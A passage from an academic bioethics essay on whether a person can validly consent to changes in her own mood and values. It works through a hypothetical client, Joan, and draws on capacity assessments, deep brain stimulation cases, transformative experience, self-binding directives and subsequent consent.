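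Researchers often measure the four abilities with an interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool. The interviewer explains the patient's condition, the recommended treatment and the alternatives, then asks about them and scores the answers. In the version for treatment decisions, a patient can score up to 6 for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. According to *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, the manual gives no pass mark, so the assessor has to decide how much ability is enough. Hindmarch and colleagues call that decision ultimately normative, because it can allow other people to choose for the patient.

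The law of England and Wales is ambiguous about how good a patient's reasons have to be. Pugh contrasts Lord Donaldson's ruling that a competent patient may decide for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent" with the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which requires the ability to weigh relevant information. In one case a judge found that a woman with anorexia could not refuse treatment, because her fear of gaining weight overpowered every other thought. The two positions are compatible if a patient may dismiss a risk for a bad reason but must be able to take it into account. An assessor could therefore ask Joan what risk would change her mind, because if no risk would, she has not weighed the risks.

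### Where low mood interferes

*Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a tradition, going back to the early nineteenth-century psychiatrist Jean-Étienne Esquirol, of regarding depression as a disorder of mood and not of mind. On this view, depression rarely affects capacity. Tiredness and poor concentration may make information harder to take in, but most patients can follow an explanation and say what they want.

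Appreciation is more vulnerable. In an article that Hindmarch and colleagues review, Sullivan and Youngner explain that helplessness can lead a patient to underestimate what she could do about an illness, guilt can make her believe she deserves to suffer, and hopelessness can leave her unable to imagine a better life. Reasoning may fail less visibly, as in the patients Jodi Halpern describes, who seem to deliberate although a fixed emotional conviction about the future has already determined their choice.

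Most of the worrying cases are refusals. A man known as John Smith, who had severe depression and treatable respiratory failure, refused medical treatment and died. No one had tried to treat his depression. But someone offered a change to her mood may also accept too easily. Carl Elliott argued that severely depressed people may fully understand a study's risks but not care enough about themselves to mind. *Nothing to Lose, Absolutely Everything to Gain* (Thomson, Segrave and colleagues, 2021) mentions an earlier study of 15 people who had received deep brain stimulation for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder, one of whom recalled, "I could have cared less about the risks." Hindmarch and colleagues reply to Elliott that too little self-concern is hard to distinguish from low self-esteem, which is common and does not automatically remove capacity.

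### What the assessments found

Researchers who measured these abilities mostly found less impairment than the case descriptions suggest. The last row of this table comes from *The ethics of research on deep brain stimulation for depression*, by Fisher, Dunn and colleagues (2012), and the other rows come from the review by Hindmarch and colleagues.

| People with depression | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
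| 92 inpatients | Treatment | 24% impaired in at least one ability; 12% in appreciation, 8% in reasoning, 5% in understanding |
| 35 inpatients, moderate or severe | Treatment | 3% to 20% impaired, depending on the cut-off; doctors judged one person incapable |
| 67 inpatients | Treatment | Clinicians using the interview judged 31% incapable |
| 96 inpatients, most with major depression | ECT | Doctors judged 22% incapable |
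| 40 inpatients, severe | ECT | High scores; 11 with psychotic symptoms did worse on appreciation, but nobody fell below the midpoint |
| 26 women, moderate | Joining research | Average scores of 23.3 out of 26 for understanding, 4.9 out of 6 for appreciation and 6.5 out of 8 for reasoning |
| 20 inpatients | Joining a lower-risk or higher-risk study | Most scored in the top range; reasoning was weakest |
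| 31 participants in DBS research | DBS | Excellent scores |

The 31% comes from a study of consecutive admissions to a psychiatric hospital, where many patients are acutely ill. Research participants have volunteered and usually passed some screening, so their high scores are weak evidence about unscreened people. Hindmarch and colleagues suspect that the interview's appreciation questions, which grew out of American court cases about refusing antipsychotic drugs, detect delusions better than they detect the effects of despair. More recently, *The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients* reported impairment on at least one measure in more than 30% of a sample of depressed patients, and linked it to previous suicide attempts.

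A judge should therefore not infer from Joan's low mood that she lacked capacity. She lives at home and has managed for decades, which puts her closer to the people who scored well. But nobody assessed her capacity, which someone should have done for a change this large.

Good scores do not guarantee that a person has understood the proposal. Fisher and colleagues found that therapeutic misconception, a failure to recognise how research differs from treatment, was still common among their 31 participants. Thomson and colleagues interviewed six people before DBS for depression, and five of them again nine to eleven months after surgery. The patients knew more about the risks of the operation than about those of the stimulation, and some of the stimulation's effects surprised them. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*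 (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025), a review of 77 publications, reports that many patients remembered key consent information poorly after DBS. Poor recall is weaker evidence of misunderstanding, because people also forget things they once understood.

Desperation could explain some of the misunderstanding, but it does not make everyone eager for deep brain stimulation. Lawrence, Kaufmann and colleagues interviewed 24 inpatients with treatment-resistant depression for *Patients' Beliefs About Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, and most had minimal interest in the procedure. The few who do volunteer may still be the most desperate.

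### Paul's argument

Better explanations might have prevented some of these surprises. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for certain experiences no explanation would be enough. She calls an experience transformative if a person cannot fully imagine it beforehand and it changes what that person wants. Her main example is having a first child. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) argues roughly as follows.

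1. To choose rationally, a person estimates how good each possible outcome would be and how likely it is. She multiplies the two, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total, its expected value.
2. In a personal choice, how good an outcome would be depends largely on what it would be like for her to live through it.
3. Some experiences are so unlike anything before them that she cannot know this in advance. Paul borrows Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. Mary learns what red looks like only when she sees it.
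4. The person therefore has no value to enter for that outcome, even if she knows exactly how likely it is.
5. The experience may also replace her core preferences, so it is unclear whether she should judge the outcome by the preferences she has now or by those she would come to have.
6. A choice based on what the experience would be like is therefore not rational, whether she accepts or declines.

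The conclusion covers only choices made on that basis. A woman who has a child to continue the family line has a different kind of reason, though Paul thinks the actual experience of parenthood could easily outweigh it.

Several philosophers dispute the third step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling already has some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Amy Kind thinks a person with a good imagination can work up to an idea of it from babysitting. Paul replies to Harman that if earlier experience taught a person enough, parenthood was not transformative for her. This makes the third step depend on the person's history, which is useful to a judge. If Joan has had contented months, even long ago, she knows roughly what the service offers. If she has never been contented,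 she is more like Mary. The fifth step does not depend on her history in this way, because even a familiar feeling could change what she wants if it lasted for years.

### What follows for consent

Paul's argument is about rational choice, but people can validly consent to things they have not chosen rationally. In *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, which is about therapy combined with a drug such as psilocybin, Jacobs (2023) separates two purposes of informed consent. One is to let the patient authorise what the doctor does, and the other is to help her choose what suits her values. Jacobs thinks that a well-prepared patient can authorise a transformative treatment, much as a person can agree to roll a die without knowing what the prize is. But she cannot check the treatment against her values if it may change them, so Jacobs concludes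 that her agreement falls short of informed consent.

This seems too strict when only the feeling is new. Surgeons accept consent from people who have never had an operation and cannot know what recovery will be like, and Jacobs agrees that unfamiliar experiences are ordinary in medicine. These patients can usually still judge the result by the values they had when they agreed. Jacobs is concerned about treatment that changes those values.

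People also consent to marriage and parenthood, which change their values. Paul has suggested that consent to parenthood might not be valid, but most people accept it. Jacobs accepts it too, but notes that spouses don't owe each other a doctor's professional duties. Yet doctors also provide fertility treatment, and they generally accept their patients' consent even though parenthood will change those patients. Jacobs explains this by pointing out that fertility patients are seeking the transformation, while someone with depression would be satisfied if the symptoms went away. This distinction fits Joan's case well, since she asked to feel better and did not ask to want different things. Her consent therefore covers the first change more clearly than the second.

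### Can outcome data replace imagination?

In *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, Villiger (2024) argues that patients can make a rational choice without imagining the experience if they know their present state is very bad and have good evidence that the treatment usually improves it. Suppose a treatment helps six people in ten and leaves the other four no worse off. A patient who rates her present life at 1 out of 10 only needs to believe that life after a successful treatment would rate above 1. If she rates her present life at 6, she needs a much better idea of what life after treatment would be like.

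Villiger contrasts a severely depressed patient with a blind saxophonist from Paul's work, who is considering surgery to give him sight. The saxophonist has a great deal to lose because he has built a life he values around sound and touch, while the patient may have very little to lose, and changing her outlook is part of the purpose of treatment. For psychedelic therapy, Villiger cites a pooled analysis in which 57% of patients responded and 45% went into remission, and two research groups in which 0.9% of participants had negative symptoms afterwards.

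These figures are encouraging, but they come from small, closely supervised trials that excluded people with psychotic or bipolar disorders. They may also leave out the harm that matters most here, a change in values for the worse. Jacobs cites a pooled analysis of psilocybin studies in which 18% of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5% said for the worse. A change for the worse can occur without negative symptoms, so a count of symptoms could miss it.

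Villiger's argument works best for people who are suffering badly, and Villiger doubts it covers most smokers who take psilocybin to help them quit. In one study of such smokers, participants had already tried to quit an average of seven times, but afterwards they often said that quitting was among the least important results. Joan falls between the smokers and the severely depressed. Her low mood is long-standing, but she manages her life and presumably values some of it. Nobody has outcome data on open-ended adjustment by a service like hers.

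### Asking people who have already changed

Another way to learn about a change is to ask people who have been through it. Villiger recommends this, partly because a patient who has heard others describe losing their sense of self will at least recognise the experience when it comes. However, psychedelics amplify expectations, so hearing these accounts may also shape her own experience.

Former patients' satisfaction is harder to use, because the alteration may have produced it. In her book, Paul imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire, and Jacobs observes that a regret rate of zero among vampires would not be very reassuring. Former patients' descriptions of what changed are more useful. If they report that they left their jobs, became vegetarian or stopped seeing old friends, Joan can judge those facts by her present values, even if they are all delighted. Relatives can often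 confirm these changes. Shaw and colleagues describe a woman who preferred the more "normal" self she became after deep brain stimulation for Tourette's syndrome, while her family worried about changes in her political and religious views.

Joan also needs to know whether the people reporting are like her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Moss argues that a statistic gives a person knowledge of her own chances only if she can rule out belonging to an exceptional group. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who declined an epidural say so, a woman planning to decline one should not rely on the overall figure. Joan lives alone, so results from people who live with their families could mislead her in the same way.

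A trial period would give her evidence about herself, but a short one could mislead her. The patients Thomson and colleagues interviewed had good moods that did not last, and many were surprised by how long it took to find the right settings. A trial is also not possible for every method, since a single psychedelic session may have effects that are hard to reverse. Change through conversation is gradual and leaves her room to reconsider, but she will already have changed a little by the time she does, as in the story of Gandhi's pills.

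### Does ignorance undermine autonomy?

These replies assume that a person who knows too little has not properly decided for herself. Taylor (2024) challenges that assumption in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*. What Taylor calls the Standard View holds that a person is less autonomous if she acts on false beliefs or in ignorance of something that would have changed her mind. For example, if a man who refuses any medicine with sexual side effects takes a blood pressure drug because his doctor lied about its side effects, it seems clear that the decision was not fully his own.

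One explanation is that he had a false belief, and another is that the doctor controlled him by giving him one. To separate the two, Taylor uses a case from the philosopher Tom Dougherty. Courtney will not store anything that belonged to a dictator, and Candace asks her to store some antique skis that were Stalin's. If Candace knows whose they were and hides it, she controls Courtney's decision. If neither of them knows, nobody controls the decision, but Courtney still does what she meant to avoid. Defenders of the Standard View say that she is not autonomous in either version, because she never authorised herself to store a dictator's skis.

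Taylor disagrees. He thinks autonomy means directing oneself, which a person can do despite ignorance or false beliefs, but not while being controlled through deception. He still thinks doctors should inform patients, because consent requires more knowledge than autonomy does. He also notes Arnon Keren and Ori Lev's intermediate position that false beliefs reduce autonomy but ignorance does not.

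The dispute matters more for what the service did to Joan than for whether her consent was valid, since Taylor agrees that ignorance can undermine consent. If the service knew that the adjustments often change people's wishes and didn't tell her, it steered her decision. If nobody knew, she made her own decision on poor information. The intermediate position also draws attention to whether Joan knows that she cannot predict how she will change or wrongly believes that only her mood will change. The service can correct that false belief with a sentence, but it cannot tell her how she will change.

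### What the modifier should disclose

Under the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery* ruling, doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this patient would. The usual list of diagnosis, risks and alternatives leaves out several things that pass this test when the aim is to change someone's mood or values.

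One thing Joan should be told is how likely her wishes are to change. The bioethicists Smith and Sisti have proposed telling patients considering psychedelic therapy that they may become more spiritual or more open to new ideas, and that the benefit may depend on such changes. Villiger thinks this link needs more emphasis, so that patients do not mistake the changes for side effects. The modifier should also give Joan any available figures, explain whether they rest on altered people's own judgments, and admit it if there are none. It should describe changes she would now dislike as well as attractive ones. She could then explain in her own words what they might mean for her life, which would test her appreciation better than a signature.

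She also needs to know who sets the level and how they decide it. The DBS patients in the trial that Thomson and colleagues studied spent five months going through a series of settings without knowing which was active, and the researchers then adjusted the stimulation for each person. One adjustment left a patient unable to stop talking, which she found very frightening. Joan should know whether the service will aim for a level she chose or one it prefers, and whether it will ask her before each increase.

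Finally, the modifier should say what it gains. If the service earns more when Joan talks to it longer, she has reason to ask whether it will set her mood for her benefit or its own. Without that information, she could easily assume that everything the service does is treatment, a mistake similar to the one Fisher and colleagues found.

Thomson and colleagues recommend repeating the consent process during long-term stimulation, and Joan's case shows why one conversation at the start would not be enough. The service could have told her the likely effects of a particular change at a stated level for a stated time. But nobody had yet chosen the later adjustments when she agreed, so the service could not explain their effects and she could not understand them.

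## Choosing the state in which to ask the person

The service could ask Joan to consent to each later adjustment as it came up, but by then it would be asking someone it had already altered. Deep brain stimulation shows how much this can matter. A doctor can ask a patient the same question with the current running (the on-state) and again after switching it off and letting the effects fade (the off-state). The answers sometimes differ, and neither state is obviously the right one to ask in. Before any change, Joan's low mood may make her too pessimistic to judge it well. Afterwards she knows what the change is like, but it may be influencing her judgment.

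### What patients wanted under stimulation

*Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* (Schermer, 2011) discusses a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder, a condition in which intrusive thoughts and repeated rituals can take over a person's day. Her psychiatrist, Damiaan Denys, pioneered deep brain stimulation for such disorders. After the operation, one group of settings left her compulsions unchanged but suddenly made her very happy. She begged him to leave the settings alone because she finally felt well. Denys told her that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched the device off.

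Schermer thinks the patient was probably competent to make her request, whether or not Denys was right about a doctor's job, because nothing in the case suggests that she could not understand and weigh the facts, and a better mood does not by itself remove that ability. The happiness might have been a symptom of mania, but Schermer warns that calling it a symptom makes it easier to dismiss. Even a competent request did not oblige Denys to continue, and it would still have been worth asking her again once the happiness had faded. If she had wanted it back, knowing that her compulsions would remain, her request would have rested on more than the mood itself. Schermer allows that a well-informed patient might reasonably prefer artificial happiness to being both disabled and miserable.

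A 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and anxiety made a similar request, according to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank. When he needed a new battery for his stimulator, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages while the man rated his well-being and anxiety out of 10. At 1 volt, his well-being was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 4 volts, his well-being reached 10, his anxiety vanished, and he said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts, he found the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. They agreed on 3 volts, which left him near normal on both scales. The next day he asked to go home a little happier than that. Synofzik refused, saying permanent rapture might be unhealthy, and the man gave in. He later stopped coming to check-ups, and the doctors lost track of him.

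Synofzik and two colleagues argued that patients do not decide how to calibrate a heart pacemaker either. Frank replies that few people understand heartbeats, but everyone is an expert on their own mood. The man's ratings partly support her, since he could tell a pleasant setting from an excessive one. But he made his request under stimulation, a day after experiencing 4 volts. A patient who moved up one setting at a time would judge each increase while in the mood the last one produced, much as Gandhi does in the story of the pills.

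Nautilus also describes an American woman whose doctors let her control the current from an electrode she had for chronic pain. She discovered that stimulation felt erotic and turned it up almost to full power. Over two years she came to neglect her husband, her children and her own hygiene, sometimes spent whole days using the device, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. This is one extreme case, from 1986, but it shows why a doctor should not treat continued use as consent. Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015) explain in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* that a reward can motivate a person strongly even if she doesn't think what she is doing is worthwhile.

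Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, describes a Dutch case, first reported by Leentjens and colleagues, of a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease. Stimulation made him permanently manic, medication did not control the mania, and his doctors did not think he could give informed consent while the device was on. With it off, he was severely disabled. He seems to have chosen to keep it on, but Richter does not say whether it was on when he chose, and the validity of his choice depends on that. If it was on, his consent was invalid by his doctors' own assessment. If it was off, he may have competently chosen a treatment that would take away his competence. The philosopher Walter Glannon finds this second possibility paradoxical, because the patient's own decision would leave him unable to decide later whether to continue.

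His choice is less paradoxical if he had good reason to dread the alternative to mania, which was severe disability. A competent person may accept a serious loss to avoid something worse. But he could not reconsider once the stimulator was on, so someone would have to switch it off from time to time and ask him again. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggests that he may have wanted to keep it on because he felt more authentic that way. Richter objects that this is speculation without the patient's own testimony.

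Another often-told case has much weaker support. In the late 1960s the neurosurgeon Vernon Mark and the psychiatrist Frank Ervin treated an engineer they called Thomas R., who is said to have agreed to brain surgery while stimulation relaxed him and to have refused when the effect wore off. Faria, a retired neurosurgeon sympathetic to the two doctors, mentions no such reversal in *Violence, mental illness, and the brain* (2013). In his account, the man had been explosively violent for 14 years, and they stimulated his amygdala but never destroyed any of it. Critics attacked Mark and Ervin for thinking that such violence often came from diseased brain tissue that surgeons could treat, and this patient's treatment led to a lawsuit whose outcome Faria did not know. The story is a useful illustration, but it is not good evidence that a patient ever gave both answers.

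### Whether stimulation changes values or behaviour

A clinician has more reason to trust an on-state answer if stimulation has not changed the patient's values. For *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 people receiving DBS for OCD, between six months and seven and a half years after surgery. Thirteen felt that they had become more themselves, four felt unchanged as people, and one felt less herself. Most of the changes they described were in how they acted, such as joking more, speaking their minds and going to birthday parties they would once have avoided. They generally reported the same convictions and moral outlook as before.

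The interviews also show that people can object to the effects of stimulation while it is on. One woman found that her sex drive had risen far beyond what she wanted, and she felt as if someone else were standing next to her. She told her therapist, they changed the settings, and she felt like herself again.

Not every interview fits the conclusion that values stayed the same. A woman whom de Haan and colleagues call Janet said she used to care more about keeping a friendship than about how she felt about a remark, but no longer did. She had lost friends and much of her interest in other people. She disliked some of these changes but believed they showed who she really was without OCD. The changes are partly in behaviour, but caring less about friendship is hard to distinguish from a change in values.

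The proportions are also a weak guide to other patients. The group was small, the interviewers chose it for variety, and therapists recommended some members because they expressed themselves well. All of them described themselves while receiving a treatment that may affect how well people notice their own changes. De Haan and colleagues cite a study of 40 people with Parkinson's disease in which relatives found the patients more impulsive and less thoughtful three months after surgery, while the patients reported no change in how carefully they thought ahead. Similarly, in one of the OCD interviews, the man who had taken to Johnny Cash thought he had become more himself, but his wife felt he was not the man she had married.

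### When the two answers differ

Maslen and colleagues imagine a woman with anorexia who validly consents to deep brain stimulation. While the current is on, she welcomes her new desires and asks for more stimulation. When it stops and the effects wear off, she is horrified and withdraws her consent. Of the four possible combinations of answers, yes in the on-state and no in the off-state is the hardest for a clinician to deal with.

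If she says yes in both states, the clinician can usually go ahead, because neither her untreated illness nor the stimulation alone explains her answer. But she might say yes both times out of a fear that the stimulation doesn't remove. Some patients with anorexia, for example, believe that doctors will force-feed them if they turn down other treatment. Maslen and colleagues therefore suggest that an independent panel should make clear to the patient that nobody is forcing her to accept. They add that DBS might be most ethical where doctors have ruled out force-feeding. Joan could likewise say yes before and after the change because she was afraid of losing her prescriptions.

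If the woman says no in both states, the clinician should stop, even if her symptoms have improved. He can ask what she dislikes and whether a different setting would help, but neither of her answers supports continuing.

She might also say yes in the off-state and no once the current is running. The clinician should then turn it down or off straight away, because she is experiencing the effects and wants them to end. Stopping usually does little harm when the treatment is reversible, and afterwards he can ask whether she would like to try another setting. If the stimulation has left her too confused to refuse competently, that is another reason to reduce it. The Parkinson's patient is an exception, because switching off may bring back a severe disability, and a clinician would need to look for a tolerable setting in between.

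The imagined woman says no in the off-state and yes in the on-state, and people may want to decide which is the real her. One argument for the on-state is that her refusal comes from her illness. Jacinta Tan and colleagues have suggested that the supreme importance some patients attach to thinness is itself pathological. The philosopher Jillian Craigie replies that this begs the question, because doctors built that way of valuing thinness into the diagnostic criteria for anorexia. One could just as easily argue that her yes comes from the stimulation. Maslen and colleagues give neither state automatic priority and advise against looking for a true self, partly because patients with anorexia already shift between frames of mind without stimulation. They want physicians to encourage her to reflect in both states and to look at how stable her preferences are over time.

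That is good advice about gathering evidence, but the clinician still has to decide whether to switch the device on tomorrow. If he does, he will be overriding the woman's current refusal. He should leave it off while she refuses, and keep talking to her. After some weeks she may look back on the on-state with less horror and agree to try it again. If she does not, he should accept her answer.

The resulting rule is that treatment requires consent in both states, and refusal in either state stops it. Sun's contrast between acting without consent and holding back supports this rule, because it implies a high standard for giving consent and a low one for withdrawing it. Under the rule, some people will lose a treatment that would have helped them because their illness makes them refuse it. That loss may be very serious in anorexia, which can kill. But Maslen and colleagues see good reasons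 not to impose DBS even where doctors may force-feed, since DBS is more invasive than force-feeding and threatens the patient's mental life more.

How the stimulation works also affects how much the clinician can learn from a yes she gives while it is on. It might strengthen her control over a compulsion to diet without removing the compulsion. She could then still choose to diet, so her yes would be fairly good evidence of what she wants. Or it might make food more appealing without changing her belief that she ought to be thin, and researchers have warned that gaining weight in that condition could be a "psychological hell". Or it might relieve her anxiety, which could improve her judgment, because anxiety can make a very thin patient believe she is fat whatever she weighs. Joan's treatment is closest to this last kind. Relief from low mood may let her judge her life more accurately, but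 it may also make her content with arrangements she would have good reason to refuse.

Finding Joan's off-state is harder than turning off a stimulator. If the service used medication, she might have withdrawal symptoms for a while, and an answer she gave while miserable from withdrawal would be little evidence of what she thinks of the treatment. If it used conversation, the closest equivalent would be a long break from those conversations, but the service is also her main company, so she might want it back because she was lonely. A fair test would have to pause the adjustments while somebody else kept her company, and even then she would keep some of the beliefs she had formed.

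### Binding oneself in advance

Some people know that their answer will change and want to settle beforehand which answer counts. In Homer's story, Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells the crew to ignore him when he begs for release. In a Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, a person who is well asks others to treat or detain her during a future psychiatric episode, even if she refuses at the time. Someone with bipolar disorder might write one because she has learned that in mania she turns down treatment she otherwise wants.

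One advantage of a directive like this is that the person herself decides which of her states should prevail, so no doctor has to guess at her true self. Another is that she may already have been through several episodes and know what they are like, unlike someone facing Paul's kind of transformative experience for the first time.

The case against such directives is that valid consent must be revocable. Sun develops it from a real event in which a woman named Jessica, about to swing into a canyon on a rope, told her boyfriend, Clayton, to push her off the cliff if she could not jump. At the edge she was terrified and told him repeatedly not to push her. He pushed her anyway, and afterwards she was glad. Sun thinks he still wronged her, because she had withdrawn her consent before he pushed her.

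One of Sun's two arguments is that Jessica could not have known when she consented how she would feel at the edge, even if she had watched dozens of videos of canyon swinging and talked to people who had done it. Her earlier consent was therefore informed enough to be valid until she revoked it, but not informed enough to count against her later refusal. This argument works well for Jessica, but less well for a person who has had ten manic episodes and can describe in detail what she will say during the eleventh.

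The other argument, from Sun, does not depend on ignorance. Sun holds that consent protects bodily integrity as well as autonomy. Autonomy concerns the choices a person would stand by when calm, while bodily integrity concerns how she experiences her body now, as the place where her inner life meets the rest of the world. A terrified or confused person may be unable to choose autonomously, but she still experiences what others do to her body and can try to fend it off. Sun concludes that nobody has the authority to take that protection away from her later self. Suppose a woman signs a directive asking for euthanasia if dementia makes her incompetent, but once it does, she wants to go on living. Killing her because of the directive would be seriously wrong.

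Self-binding directives are harder for this view, because sometimes it seems right to follow them. Sun describes a person who tells her family that if she is ever suicidal she wants to go to hospital, even against her will. Later she has a breakdown and begs them not to send her. Sun agrees that they should send her, but says they will feel something like guilt, and takes this as a sign that they have overridden a real claim. Sun thinks the feeling is more than distress at seeing her suffer, and compares it to the guilt someone feels after breaking a promise of honesty to a spouse to protect a friend. The comparison makes this reading plausible, but feelings of this kind cannot settle the question alone.

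If Sun is right, the danger to the patient justifies the family's action, and the directive does not amount to consent. It can still be very useful, because it records what she wants when she is well and can include which hospital or drug she prefers. But a directive would be much less useful to a modifier whose client is in no danger. If Joan had signed an instruction to keep adjusting her even if she objected, the service would not be justified in following it once she did.

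### Why a present refusal defeats past consent

Most people accept, without asking why, that consent can be withdrawn. Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, finds this puzzling. In his example, Alfred has long wanted an earring and makes an appointment for a friend to pierce his ear. On the day, he loses his nerve and says no. The friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve and regrets it later, but still must not pierce his ear.

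Respect for Alfred's autonomy doesn't by itself explain this, because his earlier decision was his own too. The explanation also can't be that the past never binds anyone, because changing his mind would not release Alfred from a promise to help a friend move house. Dougherty therefore looks for the answer in how well different rules would serve people. One rule lets a present refusal defeat past consent, and the opposite rule makes a person's first consent final.

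Letting people revoke consent is somewhat better than making their first consent final, because it is more flexible. People learn more over time, and their ideas about what matters often improve, so they benefit from being able to change their minds. But each rule has a workaround, which reduces this advantage. If first consent were final, people could consent on condition that they still wanted the alteration on the day. If consent is revocable, someone who wants to be held to a decision can promise to pay a penalty for backing out.

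Dougherty puts more weight on the mistakes people would make. Anyone about to touch another person can usually ask her what she wants now, and she is the best authority on that. But both of them have to rely on memory to establish what she agreed to last week and whether she attached conditions. Under a rule of final consent, a man who forced sex on an unwilling woman could claim that he had reasonably understood her earlier invitation as unconditional. He would have much less room for that excuse under a rule that present refusal wins.

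The rule applies only to "well-formed" refusals, meaning that the person is in a suitable state of mind. If the Sirens' song has driven Odysseus mad, his crew may ignore him. Dougherty also thinks a surgeon may plausibly carry on when a patient who agreed to surgery without anaesthetic begs him to stop, because pain and fear have disturbed the patient's mind. Sun disagrees, since pain and fear are good reasons to withdraw consent and calm people tend to underestimate them. There is a further reason to side with Sun about alterations of mood, because a modifier that could set aside refusals from a disturbed mind would be judging the state of a mind it was adjusting.

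The philosopher Andy Egan invented a version of the story that is closer to Joan's situation. The song of his Subtle Sirens leaves Odysseus calm and rational but changes what he wants, so that he would now rather spend his life listening than go home to his wife and son. He asks his crew to untie him. Dougherty thinks they must, because otherwise they are holding a rational man against his will. When he put the case to an audience of philosophers at a conference, they voted 27 to 10 that the crew could keep Odysseus tied up. The vote proves little, but it suggests that many people distrust a calm answer when they know that an outside influence produced the preference behind it.

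Sun discusses a similar change without Sirens, using an example from Derek Parfit. A young socialist nobleman expects to inherit a fortune and to grow more conservative with age. He signs a document giving the money to the peasants, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, whatever he says later. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Sun argues that the wife plainly faces a dilemma, which she would not if the young man had had full authority over his later self. Sun accepts that consent can sometimes be irrevocable when it concerns property, so the older man's claim would be stronger still if the document concerned his body.

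### If the modifier can remove the wish to withdraw

Odysseus asks his crew to untie him, so they know that his present wishes conflict with his earlier ones. But suppose Joan can stop the adjustments whenever she likes, and the adjustments also keep her from ever wanting to. The service never overrides a refusal, so it never breaks the rule that a present refusal takes priority.

It does undermine the reasons for the rule. Dougherty values flexibility because people learn and their judgment tends to improve, but Joan's preferences would have changed because of the service. Asking her would still reveal what she wants now, but not whether she would have objected if the service had left that wish alone. Her not objecting would therefore be poor evidence that she has no reason to object.

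If, as Sun argues, Joan has no authority to give up her later self's ability to protect her body, it is hard to see how she could have the authority to give up the wish to protect it. Losing the wish may be worse, because a person who has lost only the ability can still plead, and someone may listen. Sun's argument covers only bodily consent, so it applies more clearly to an implant or a drug than to conversation, though a long conversation could remove the wish just as completely.

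Consent can still be valid when a treatment leaves someone with no wish to stop, since successful treatment usually does. A man whose painkillers work does not want them withdrawn, but he would still complain if they made him sick. The woman who objected to her raised sex drive could likewise still object while under stimulation. A judge can therefore ask whether Joan still notices and objects to things she dislikes, including things the service does. If she used to query her bills and now cheerfully accepts every charge, her approval of the adjustments counts for less too.

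Joan could also use self-binding for the opposite purpose. Before the first adjustment, she could instruct the service to stop on a fixed date and to restart only if she asked after the effects had worn off. A contented Joan might protest when the date came. But the service would be refraining from altering her, which is much easier to justify than altering her against her will. The service therefore has a stronger reason to follow an advance instruction to stop than one to continue.

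Richter thinks advance provisions could help patients who fall into an untreatable mania, but that removing an implant because the patient's personality has changed would be far too intrusive if the patient now wants to keep it, even if he had asked for its removal beforehand. Letting a course of adjustments lapse, unlike removing an implant, does not require operating on someone who refuses. A lapse can still be painful, as it probably was for the woman whose happy settings Denys switched off. The pause should last only until the effects have faded and someone has asked Joan properly. If she still wants the adjustments, the service can resume them.

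## Weighing the person's approval after the change

Joan now says she is glad of the change. Someone defending the service could argue that her approval makes the change permissible after the fact, as valid consent would have done beforehand. They could also argue, more modestly, that her approval is evidence that the change was good for her, or was what she had wanted all along. Her approval might be good evidence even if it doesn't make the change permissible, so a judge has to assess the two claims separately.

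### Consent after the fact

The idea that later approval can justify earlier treatment comes from the debate about paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. In 1972 the philosopher Gerald Dworkin described parents who restrict a child as wagering that the child will eventually see they were right. He emphasized what the child "will come to welcome" rather than what the child welcomes now. *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang 2009) credits Dworkin with the idea but notes that he confined it to parents and never developed it.

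Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, extended it to adults and tried to base all justified paternalism on actual consent. On her account, a person can consent before or after the interference. Consent afterwards can be unspoken, as long as the person is disposed to give it if asked or told something relevant. John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge fits this well. An officer who has no time to warn him may seize him, and once the man hears about the bridge, he will almost certainly not object. Carter's view is attractive because the officer does not have to claim to know better than the man how he should live.

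Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, found it "surpassingly mysterious" that consent given today could remove a right the person still held yesterday. In a later book he added that the person might be struck by lightning before she approved, so whether the interference was permissible would depend on luck. He also imagined a gang who knock a traveller unconscious, which makes him miss a plane that then explodes. The traveller may be very grateful, but the gang had no right to hit him.

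Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, reports a similar example from Tziporah Kasachkoff. If someone steals a woman's property and she later approves, the theft does not become borrowing. Gunderson explains that a right against treatment without consent is meant to stop people from acting until they have consent, and it would give little protection if they could act first and find out later whether the person approved.

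Chwang replies that if these objections count against later approval, they count equally against consent given in advance. Bad luck, for instance, can also undermine advance consent, as when someone tricks a surgeon into believing that a patient agreed when she had refused. If we judge people by the facts, both the surgeon and a rescuer whose subject died too soon to approve acted without consent, but neither did anything wrong if we judge them by what they reasonably expected.

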